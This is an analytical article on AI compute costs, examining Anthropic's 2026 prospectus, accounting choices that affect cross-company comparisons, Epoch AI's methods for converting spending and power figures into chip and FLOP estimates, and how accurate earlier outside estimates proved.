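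The prospectus breaks down Anthropic's costs both by purpose and by what the money bought. The purposes include cost of revenue (the cost of serving paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing. In the breakdown by what the money bought, compute and infrastructure is the largest item, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. That amount is spread across the purpose categories, so adding it to cost of revenue would count some compute spending twice.

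| Expense by purpose, first half of 2026 | Total | Compute within it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.38 billion | At most $2.38 billion |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.2 billion | At most $0.64 billion (estimate) |
| Research and development | About $9.7 billion | At least $5.93 billion, with the line below (estimate) |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | Included in the line above |
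| All operating expenses | $16.98 billion | $8.95 billion |

The compute estimates come from Tom's Hardware and the sales figure from Hindustan Times. The total is revenue plus the operating loss. The research figure follows from an illustrative calculation in OnlyCFO, which found that Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) would be about 55.5% if half of research and development counted as cost of revenue. With revenue of $16.29 billion, that implies research and development spending of about $9.7 billion. "Everything else" is the remainder.

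Compute and infrastructure cost $18.81 billion in the first nine months of 2026, out of $34.50 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile. That was $14.4 billion, or 329%, more than in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express. Subtracting first-half spending from the nine-month total leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined.

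That jump overstates how much more computing Anthropic got. About $5 billion of the third-quarter cost was for short-term capacity, which CNN Chile reports was significantly more expensive than capacity under the multi-year agreements. Strauss and O'Reilly calculate that compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter while revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third. Anthropic's efficiency may not have changed, since paying more for the same chips would also lower that ratio.

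Compute expense also differs from compute use. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and recognises the cost as the capacity becomes available, whether or not it is used, so idle chips add to the expense without adding any FLOP. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so few chips were probably idle in this period, but that could change as suppliers deliver more.

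### How much of the bill was training

Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. Outsiders can only estimate upper and lower bounds for each share.

Cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, so serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost at most another $640 million. It doesn't explain that figure, but its equivalent for the first half of 2025, $119 million, is about equal to Anthropic's entire sales and marketing expense for that period. The outlet apparently assumed that the cost of free use is included in that expense and can't exceed it. Subtracting both amounts leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use.

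The upper limit is less certain. If free use cost nothing and cost of revenue were entirely compute, then training, research and internal use would come to $6.57 billion, or 73%. But software companies often include other expenses in cost of revenue, such as support staff and payment processing. If these made up a fifth of Anthropic's cost of revenue, the upper limit would rise to $7.05 billion, or 79%.

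The $5.93 billion covers experiments, abandoned runs and the computation Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude, as well as final training runs, so these figures don't give the cost of training a model. Internal use may be substantial, since by Anthropic's count Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Final training runs could be most of the remainder or a small part of it, and the expense lines don't show which.

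Outsiders often blur this distinction when they reuse figures. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI treated this as the cost of Anthropic's research compute. That reading is reasonable, because few companies account for final runs separately, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". But someone who copies the $4.1 billion from a chart as "training cost" may well compare it with DeepSeek's $5.576 million. Companies can separate research compute from inference in public filings, as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed in January 2026.

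The undisclosed rule for sharing out the pool also affects profit margins. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to allocate the cost of its expensive short-term capacity among its workloads. This example assumes that serving paying customers took 30% of all chip-hours and that short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as the others; both figures are invented. If Anthropic charged every workload the average price, serving would cost $2.96 billion and the gross margin would be 83%. If it reasoned that customer demand had forced it to buy the extra chips, and charged customers' chip-hours at the short-term price, serving would cost $4.42 billion and the margin would be 74%. Both rules are defensible, and the total compute expense is the same under either.

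Gross margins also depend on whether free users are counted. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* repeated two sets of Anthropic margins that The Information had reported. For paying users alone, the gross margin was −94% in 2024 and was expected to reach 50% in 2025. With free users included, it was −109% in 2024 and was expected to reach 47% in 2025. Anyone comparing two developers' margins needs to know which version each one uses, particularly if one has far more free users than the other.

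The newsletter OnlyCFO questions whether the line between serving and research means much for Anthropic's business. Software companies also book development as research, but they can usually sell what they have built for several years. At Anthropic, models released in the six months to the end of September 2026 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If the company has to replace its models that often to keep its customers, part of its training spending is a running cost of current sales. OnlyCFO therefore moved half of research and development into cost of revenue, which lowers the gross margin for the first half of the year from 85% to about 55.5%. It calls that share arbitrary. The argument supports moving some of the cost, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much, because outsiders don't know how research spending is split between the next model and work that may never reach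 customers.

### Accounting choices that make companies hard to compare

Two companies can buy the same computing, sell the same service, and follow accounting rules, but still publish different figures. Four issues matter most for AI developers, and each affects a different part of the accounts.

**Gross or net revenue.** Some businesses get Claude through a cloud provider (Microsoft, Google or Amazon) instead of directly from Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, the provider collects the customer's payment, deducts its own fee and hands over what is left. A developer can book such a sale gross, recording the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense, or net, recording only what it receives. Under accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether the developer controls the service before the customer gets it, which can be a matter of judgement when the cloud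 company runs the model on its own machines.

Anthropic records partner fees as an expense, which implies that it books sales through cloud companies gross. These sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If that whole increase went to the cloud companies and Anthropic had booked the sales net, its revenue would have been about $13.6 billion instead of $16.3 billion. Compute and infrastructure would then have equalled 66% of revenue instead of 55%, with no change in the compute bill or the operating loss. Compute-to-revenue ratios are therefore unreliable for comparing developers unless they book these sales the same way.

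Payments to a cloud partner are also a poor measure of compute spending. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft. The figures come from accounts that OpenAI didn't file publicly; the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing capacity but also takes a share of its revenue, so the payments can't be treated as compute spending alone.

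**Leases.** Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as capacity became available. In 2026 it began leasing equipment directly on a large scale, including five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company, with rent of about $161 billion before interest. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the accounts treat these leases more like investments in equipment. Under US rules, a company with this kind of lease, called a finance lease, records the equipment as an asset and the future rent as a debt. It then spreads the asset's cost over the lease and reports the interest separately, below operating profit.

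Suppose a developer pays $10 billion at the end of each year for five years. If the contract is accounted for as a cloud service, the developer reports $10 billion of compute expense a year. If it is accounted for as a finance lease at 8% interest, the developer records an asset worth about $39.9 billion at the start and spreads that amount over five years, for an operating expense of about $8 billion a year. The other $10 billion or so over the five years is reported as interest. The chips and cash payments are the same, but under the lease the developer's compute expense is a fifth lower and its operating profit is higher.

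Capital expenditure can also exclude these leases. Companies' accounts record repayments on a finance lease as debt repayment, not as capital expenditure or an operating cost. OnlyCFO reports that Anthropic had free cash flow of $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, calculated as operating cash flow of $3.9 billion minus capital expenditure of $482 million. As the leases begin, free cash flow will leave out most of the rent on them. The effect is likely to be large, because the leases Anthropic had signed but not yet started, mostly for compute and infrastructure, grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026.

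**Depreciation periods.** A company that owns its chips has to estimate how long they will be useful. That estimate determines the yearly expense, so revising it changes the expense even when the equipment stays the same. In January 2025, Meta and Amazon revised their estimates in opposite directions. Meta lengthened the assumed life of some servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its depreciation that year by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, and expected this to lower its operating income by about $0.7 billion.

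Depreciation matters less directly for a developer that rents chips, since the owner bears the risk that they become obsolete and presumably charges for it. A five-year lease largely settles how many years the cost should be spread over. If the developer can't cancel the lease, it also takes on the risk of obsolescence, because it must keep paying for the chips in the fifth year even if much better ones are available.

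**Capital expenditure that also serves other businesses.** Amazon's annual report for 2024 gives cash capital expenditure of $77.7 billion, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. This covers warehouses and the delivery network as well as data centres, which also store files and run websites for customers unconnected with AI. Amazon didn't report a separate amount for AI. In February 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the vast majority of the spending planned for that year would go to AI for the cloud business, which is helpful but doesn't give an exact amount. Treating the whole sum as AI spending overstates it. Even after subtracting the warehouses, an analyst has to guess how the remaining capacity divides between AI and ordinary cloud customers, and how much of the AI part Amazon rents to developers such as Anthropic, whose own accounts already include the rent.

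## How outsiders convert money and power into compute

AI companies mostly report compute in dollars or, in OpenAI's case, gigawatts. Outsiders have to convert these figures to compare them with chip counts or FLOP thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus didn't remove this need, because Tom's Hardware found that it lists chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but gives neither each supplier's share nor any figure in gigawatts.

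The arithmetic is simple, but most steps need a number that the company hasn't published, so the analyst has to assume one.

| Conversion | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|
| Annual bill to spending rate on a given date | How spending grew within the year |
| Spending rate to number of chips | The average price of a chip-hour |
| Reported gigawatts to power for computing equipment | Whether the figure includes cooling and other building loads |
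| Equipment power to number of chips | Which chips the company has, and how many watts each one needs |
| Number of chips to FLOP | Numerical precision and utilisation |
| All FLOP to research FLOP | How much capacity serves customers |
| Research FLOP to final training runs | How much goes to experiments and unreleased models |

The most detailed public example is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers the first four conversions for five developers and lists a range for each uncertain input.

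### From a bill to a number of chips

Epoch AI had no figure for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2024, so it started from the company's spending on cloud computing, which The Information had reported as $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI wanted to know how many chips Anthropic was using on 31 December 2024, when its spending rate was well above that year's average. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.7 a year, the two bills imply a rate of about $4 billion a year on that date. Epoch AI thought growth had probably sped up during 2025, which would mean a lower rate at the start of that year, and its central estimate was $3.58 billion.

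The next step needs a price. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic paid less, about $1.95 for each H100-equivalent, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the 2024 bill by the same price gives only 146,000, which estimates the average fleet during the year.

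Epoch AI uses the chips' rated speeds for 8-bit numbers, so the 209,000 figure measures the capacity available to Anthropic. It isn't adjusted for idle chips or for how well Anthropic's software runs on each type of chip.

### Which assumption matters most

Epoch AI calculates its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the answers.

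For a simple multiplication or division, one can get nearly the same interval by hand. Let R be the top of an interval divided by the bottom. If the errors in two inputs are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, then:

(ln R)² ≈ (ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)²

The interval for Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2024 is $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, so R₁ is 1.64. The interval for the price is $1.51 to $2.52, so R₂ is 1.67. The formula gives a combined R of 2.04, close to the 2.06 in Epoch AI's result. Multiplying the two ratios would give 2.73, which is too wide because the spending rate is unlikely to be at the top of its range when the price is at the bottom of its own.

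Measured by the squared terms, price accounts for about 52% of the uncertainty and the spending rate for 48%. The spending rate depends on the timing of growth during 2025 and on the two reported bills, which Epoch AI assumes could be off by about 20%. By the same method, timing accounts for roughly a quarter of the total uncertainty and the bills for roughly a fifth.

Better accounts would therefore still leave a wide interval. Exact annual bills would narrow it only to about 153,000 to 286,000. Exact quarterly accounts could also settle the timing, but uncertainty about the price would still leave a range of about 162,000 to 270,000. The $7.33 billion that Reuters reported for 2025 is within Epoch AI's range for that year's bill.

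Prices have since become harder to guess. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, from July 2026, says that spot prices (the cost of renting chips without a long contract) had risen by more than 40% since February, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the spot price. Epoch AI puts that deal at $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, equivalent to around 280,000 H100s, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Someone who knew only the monthly payment and assumed an hourly price of $1.50, typical for a three-year contract in August 2025, would conclude that Google had rented 840,000 H100-equivalents instead of 280,000.

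Expensive short-term capacity has probably also raised the average price Anthropic pays for compute. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts its payments to SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month. Price changes like this affect how well spending measures growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) measures the company's growth from a 2023 bill of $433 million. The fourfold rate is in dollars, so computing capacity grew faster than that in years when chips became cheaper and more slowly when they became more expensive.

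### Two estimates for OpenAI

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has directly published its power capacity over several years. To convert OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI first had to decide what it covers. Data-centre operators distinguish IT power, which servers and networking equipment draw, from facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assigned a 90% probability to the figure being IT power. In the remaining cases, it treated the figure as facility power and divided it by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also made a small upward adjustment for possible inaccuracy in OpenAI's number, and reached a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

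The number of chips then depends on the mix of chip types. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. With 1,950 megawatts, an all-H100 fleet would therefore come to 1.34 million H100-equivalents, and an all-GB200 fleet would come to 2.36 million.

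OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI inferred it from Nvidia's sales. It assumed that OpenAI added chips each year in the same proportions as Nvidia had sold them, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Assuming a longer delay gives fewer newer chips and a lower total. Epoch AI estimated the total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also made an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, using the same kind of calculation as for Anthropic.

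| Date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is evidence against a large error in either one. If OpenAI had paid twice the assumed price, or if half of the 1.9 gigawatts had not been switched on, the estimates would probably have been much further apart.

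The agreement is only partial confirmation, though, because Epoch AI didn't choose the assumptions independently. A note in its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) treats the gigawatts as IT power partly because technology companies usually quote power this way, and partly because the result is closer to the estimate from spending. Reading the gigawatts as facility power would lower the estimate by up to about 30% according to the May article, but by more according to the September documentation, which puts the result at just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

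Comparing the two estimates wouldn't reveal an omission they share, either. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power and spending figures probably both exclude those chips. Including them could add about 25% to OpenAI's total. Whether to count them is debatable, because OpenAI received a share of the revenue until April 2026 but couldn't move the chips to its own research.

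The 6% gap between the estimates is also partly luck, given how wide their intervals are. At the end of 2024, the spending estimate was 32% above the power estimate. The intervals still overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the difference affects estimates of growth. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI published a power figure for each year-end, so Epoch AI doesn't have to guess the spending rate on that date.

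Evidence from a supplier would be a better check, but the available evidence is vague. Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but it gave no figure. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### A rival's figure for Anthropic

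Power and spending figures give conflicting estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's in 2025. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about 75% of OpenAI's 1.9. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI relied mainly on the memo and estimated that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. By the formula above, around four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the power figure, which Epoch AI allowed to range from about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, and the rest comes from the efficiency of the chips. Epoch AI also had to guess how much of the fleet consisted of Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. But raising the assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the central estimate by only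 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

OpenAI was writing about a competitor, so it had a reason to make its own lead look large. If this influenced the memo, the 1.4 gigawatt figure is probably too low, which would make the conflict with the spending figures worse.

Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations, which could all be partly right:

- Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in 2025. It would then have had a large fleet in December but paid for much of it for only a few months.
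- Its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's.
- Its chips may do less computing per watt than OpenAI's.
- The power figure and the cloud bill may use different accounting methods.

Timing can explain some of the gap. The May article cites reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. If Anthropic was already close to that rate in December and OpenAI's spending had grown steadily to about $24 billion a year, the ratio would be around 50%.

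Cheaper chips could explain much of what remains. If these spending rates and Epoch AI's power-based compute estimates are right, Anthropic paid about $1.15 per H100-equivalent per hour and OpenAI about $1.60. A discount of nearly 30% is plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, but neither company has published its prices.

Differences in computing per watt explain little of the conflict. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's fleet did only about 3% less computing per watt than OpenAI's, so Anthropic still had 68% of OpenAI's compute. Adjusting for the one accounting difference that Epoch AI describes in detail makes the conflict slightly worse. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on its partners' cloud services, which make up roughly 10% of its compute, whereas OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Without that expense,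 Anthropic's bill would be about 38% of OpenAI's.

Data centers provide a check that doesn't depend on the memo. Amazon built a large campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A site in Mississippi may have added another 200,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less certain that Anthropic was the only user. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. This fits a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, but it could also fit the roughly 850,000 obtained by applying OpenAI's $1.60 rate to Anthropic's $12 billion.

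### How much goes into final training runs

The size of a company's fleet doesn't show how much compute went into any released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared the estimated cost of those runs with the research compute spending that each company disclosed when it listed its shares in Hong Kong. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

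| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates for the Chinese companies run in the opposite direction from the Anthropic calculation, from FLOP to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

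Dividing a training run's total FLOP by a chip's peak speed, its utilisation and 3,600 seconds per hour gives the chip-hours needed, which are then multiplied by the hourly price. For most models, Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour would take 1.12 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. The same run would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

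They ran 50,000 simulations, each applying the same price and utilisation to all of a company's models. This is sensible because a company that pays a high price for one run probably pays a high price for the others. Drawing a new price for each model would have let errors cancel out when the costs were added together, making the interval misleadingly narrow.

Companies pay for training some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu also assumed a lag and matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

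The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Cost is inversely proportional to utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 10% for the main text's range and about 3% for the appendix's, so the same reinforcement learning is about three times as expensive under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of a run's FLOP, switching to the appendix's range would raise the cost of the whole run by around 44%. The article doesn't explain which range produced the published shares.

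The most important uncertainty for MiniMax is the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. The company didn't publish enough about it for a precise compute estimate. Denain and Wu put the cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, although $18 million is more than half of the roughly $32 million estimated for final runs (22.6% of $141 million in research spending). Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of research spending falls to 12.2%. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises the share to about 16% at the bottom of its cost range and about 48% at the top.

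Final runs are a minority of spending even at the highest of these figures, so the article's main conclusion holds up well. The comparison between companies is less certain. Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, which would let them spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

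Z.ai's figure of $216 million covers fees paid to outside computing services but excludes the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns and uses for research. Including that hardware would increase total research spending and push the share below 12.3%. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relied mainly on outside services, in which case the correction would be small.

These are also shares of spending rather than FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments, while engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If research achieved half the utilisation of final runs, MiniMax's 22.6% of spending would correspond to about 37% of the FLOP, and OpenAI's 9.6% to about 17%.

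Developers could replace some of these guesses with published figures. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### From chips to a compute threshold

A company with Anthropic's estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at full speed with 16-bit numbers. To estimate how much of that compute goes to final runs, an outsider might assume utilisation of 15% to 35%, as Denain and Wu do for pre-training. The outsider might also assume that research takes between half and three-quarters of compute, since OpenAI's research share was about three-quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025. The three-company study suggests that 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute goes to final runs.

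The middle values of these ranges give a total of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the year's final training runs. If each range is a 90% interval, the errors are independent, and shares of spending approximate shares of FLOP, the combined interval runs from about 6.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶. Utilisation and the share for final runs each add more uncertainty than the number of chips does. By this estimate, a model that used nearly all of this compute would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but might or might not exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶.

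## How accurate outside estimates have been

Outside estimates are reliable if they are close to authoritative figures that come out later, if people working independently reach similar answers, and if their error ranges contain the true value about as often as stated. An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another. A range of $1 billion to $100 billion would almost certainly contain Anthropic's compute bill for 2025, but it is too wide to be useful. Two analysts who rely on the same leaked document will reach the same figure even if the document is wrong.

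Anthropic's prospectus lets readers check many earlier figures for the company's spending and revenue. It is much less useful for chips and FLOP, because it doesn't quantify them.

### Spending and revenue

Epoch AI based its chip estimates for Anthropic partly on The Information's reports of the company's cloud bills for 2024 and 2025. Reuters described the draft prospectus's 2025 figure of $7.33 billion as a threefold rise from 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024.

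Other figures from before the filing can be tested the same way. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* (2025) used an estimate of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record*, a compilation of press reports, gave results for the first quarter of 2026 and projections for the second. The table's outside figure for compute is that first-quarter revenue multiplied by $0.71, the compute spending per dollar of revenue that PitchBook reported. The full-year projections come from The Information, as reported by The Decoder. Most of the filed revenue figures appear in a company profile by Sacra, a research firm.

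| Quantity | Outside figure | Anthropic's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | Small |
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Compute, first quarter of 2026 | About $3.4 billion | About $3.4 billion | Almost none |
| Revenue, January to September 2025 | $2.55 billion | $2.545 billion | Almost none |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.731 billion | 1% too high |
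| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 (projection) | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | 6% too low |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 (projection) | $559 million | $974 million | 43% too low |
| Revenue, 2026 (projection from November 2025) | $15.2 billion | $33.24 billion in nine months | Less than half |

Estimates for periods that had already ended were close, and the longest forecast was by far the least accurate. Some of the differences may not be errors. Anthropic's expense line covers "compute and infrastructure", which may include items that a cloud bill leaves out, and The Information may have reported its total before the company closed its books for 2025. The profit projection, however, may have been much further off than the table suggests. PitchBook believed that the projected $559 million left out the cost of paying staff in shares. If so, it should be compared with Anthropic's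 adjusted operating profit, which was about $2.2 billion.

Most of these figures were also leaks of Anthropic's own numbers. Palazzolo writes in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* that she and other reporters had already published many of the details in the prospectus. The close match therefore shows that the reporters had good sources, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider without such sources could have worked out the same totals.

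Epoch AI had to infer Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2024, which it put at $3.58 billion a year. The prospectus allows one test of that estimate. Tom's Hardware gives the filed compute expense for the first half of 2025 as $2.33 billion, an annual rate of about $4.7 billion around the end of March. If spending grew steadily from the 2024 average to that level, the rate at the end of December was about $3.7 billion, 3% above Epoch AI's estimate. The other main input, the price per chip-hour, has not been tested.

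Forecasts for large groups of companies can be very accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter, and it later reported an actual total of $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). This was much easier than estimating one private developer's costs, because the cloud companies publish their spending every quarter, errors for individual companies partly cancel out, and Epoch AI used its own definition for both numbers.

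OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 could provide a second test of outside estimates for a standalone developer, but the comparison available so far is misleading. The payments to Microsoft that Cape Fear Advisors describes nearly equal the $16.3 billion cloud bill that Epoch AI used for OpenAI. This could be a coincidence, because those payments aren't all for compute and OpenAI also rents chips from other companies.

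### A gross margin of 44% or 85%

In June 2026, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter was "tracking at approximately 44%". It treated all revenue left after compute costs as gross profit, and its figures put those costs at $0.71 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and a projected $0.56 in the second. Based on the filing, gross margin for the first half was about 85%.

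The inputs explain only a small part of this gap. The filed accounts imply that compute cost about $0.72 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and $0.48 in the second, so the first-quarter figure was accurate and the second-quarter projection was somewhat too high. With the correct second-quarter figure, PitchBook's method would have given 52%. Assuming the second-quarter margin was close to the half-year average, the other 33 points or so arise because PitchBook deducted all compute, including training and research, instead of only the cost of serving paying customers.

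Revenue left after all compute costs is a useful measure, and someone worried about the cost of replacing models might well prefer it, but calling it gross margin was a mistake. PitchBook's valuation table then sorted possible outcomes by gross margin, with "55%+" in the most favourable one, worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. Putting the filed 85% into that table would move Anthropic from the middle row to the top one, even though most of the difference comes from the definition. Sacra avoids this problem by warning that the ratio of revenue to compute expense "does not establish a gross margin".

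PitchBook wrote in advance that if compute costs rose again relative to revenue in the third quarter, that would count against its more optimistic reading and mean the second-quarter improvement was a "timing artifact". Compute costs rose to $0.58 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic attributed the weaker margin mainly to its expensive short-term capacity.

PitchBook also gave a range of $35 billion to $44 billion for Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Anthropic had already recorded $33.24 billion by the end of September, so its revenue would have to fall by 37% from the third quarter to the fourth to stay within that range.

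### From $518 billion to $895.4 billion

Press figures for Anthropic's spending commitments rose by almost three-quarters in five weeks. Some of the increase came from new contracts, but much of it came from different choices about what to include in the total.

| Published | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a draft prospectus |
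| Late October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| Late October | About $750 billion | More than $600 billion of commitments, plus up to $150 billion under negotiation |
| Late October | Up to $807 billion | Contracts listed in the public prospectus, at their maximum values |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |
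| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), which carries the original Reuters report, gives enough detail to reconstruct the first total. Anthropic had agreed to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and had Broadcom-related leases worth $161.2 billion. These add up to $413.7 billion, the "about 80 per cent" of the total that Anthropic couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of use. Adding up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI and $20 billion for AMD gives $518.2 billion. So a total introduced with "at least" included the largely cancellable xAI contract at its maximum value.

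The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October left the total for its contracts blank, as International Business Times noted, so reporters had to add them up. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Muppidi and Hirsch gave the New York Times' tally of up to $807 billion and warned that some contracts were easier for Anthropic to leave than others.

Most of the increase from $518 billion to roughly $800 billion can be traced. The maximum for SpaceX had risen by $36 billion and the minimum for Google by $3.4 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that weren't among the original six partners. With another $150 billion of capacity for later years, the total comes to about $794 billion. The New York Times may have calculated its figure differently, but this sum shows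 that the earlier figure could have been correct.

The $150 billion is the least certain part of the $567 billion total. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which summarises a Fortune article, describes it as capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) describes what seems to be the same amount as deals still under negotiation. UA.News also dates the other $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to believe because Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts in 2026. The figure may come from notes to the 2025 accounts that also list later contracts.

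Anthropic published a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), "substantially all" of it was for compute and infrastructure. Sacra says the total includes short-term commitments, leases that haven't started and agreements signed after 30 September. About half, $447.5 billion, falls before 2031, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The minimum for Google had risen again, to about $121.3 billion.

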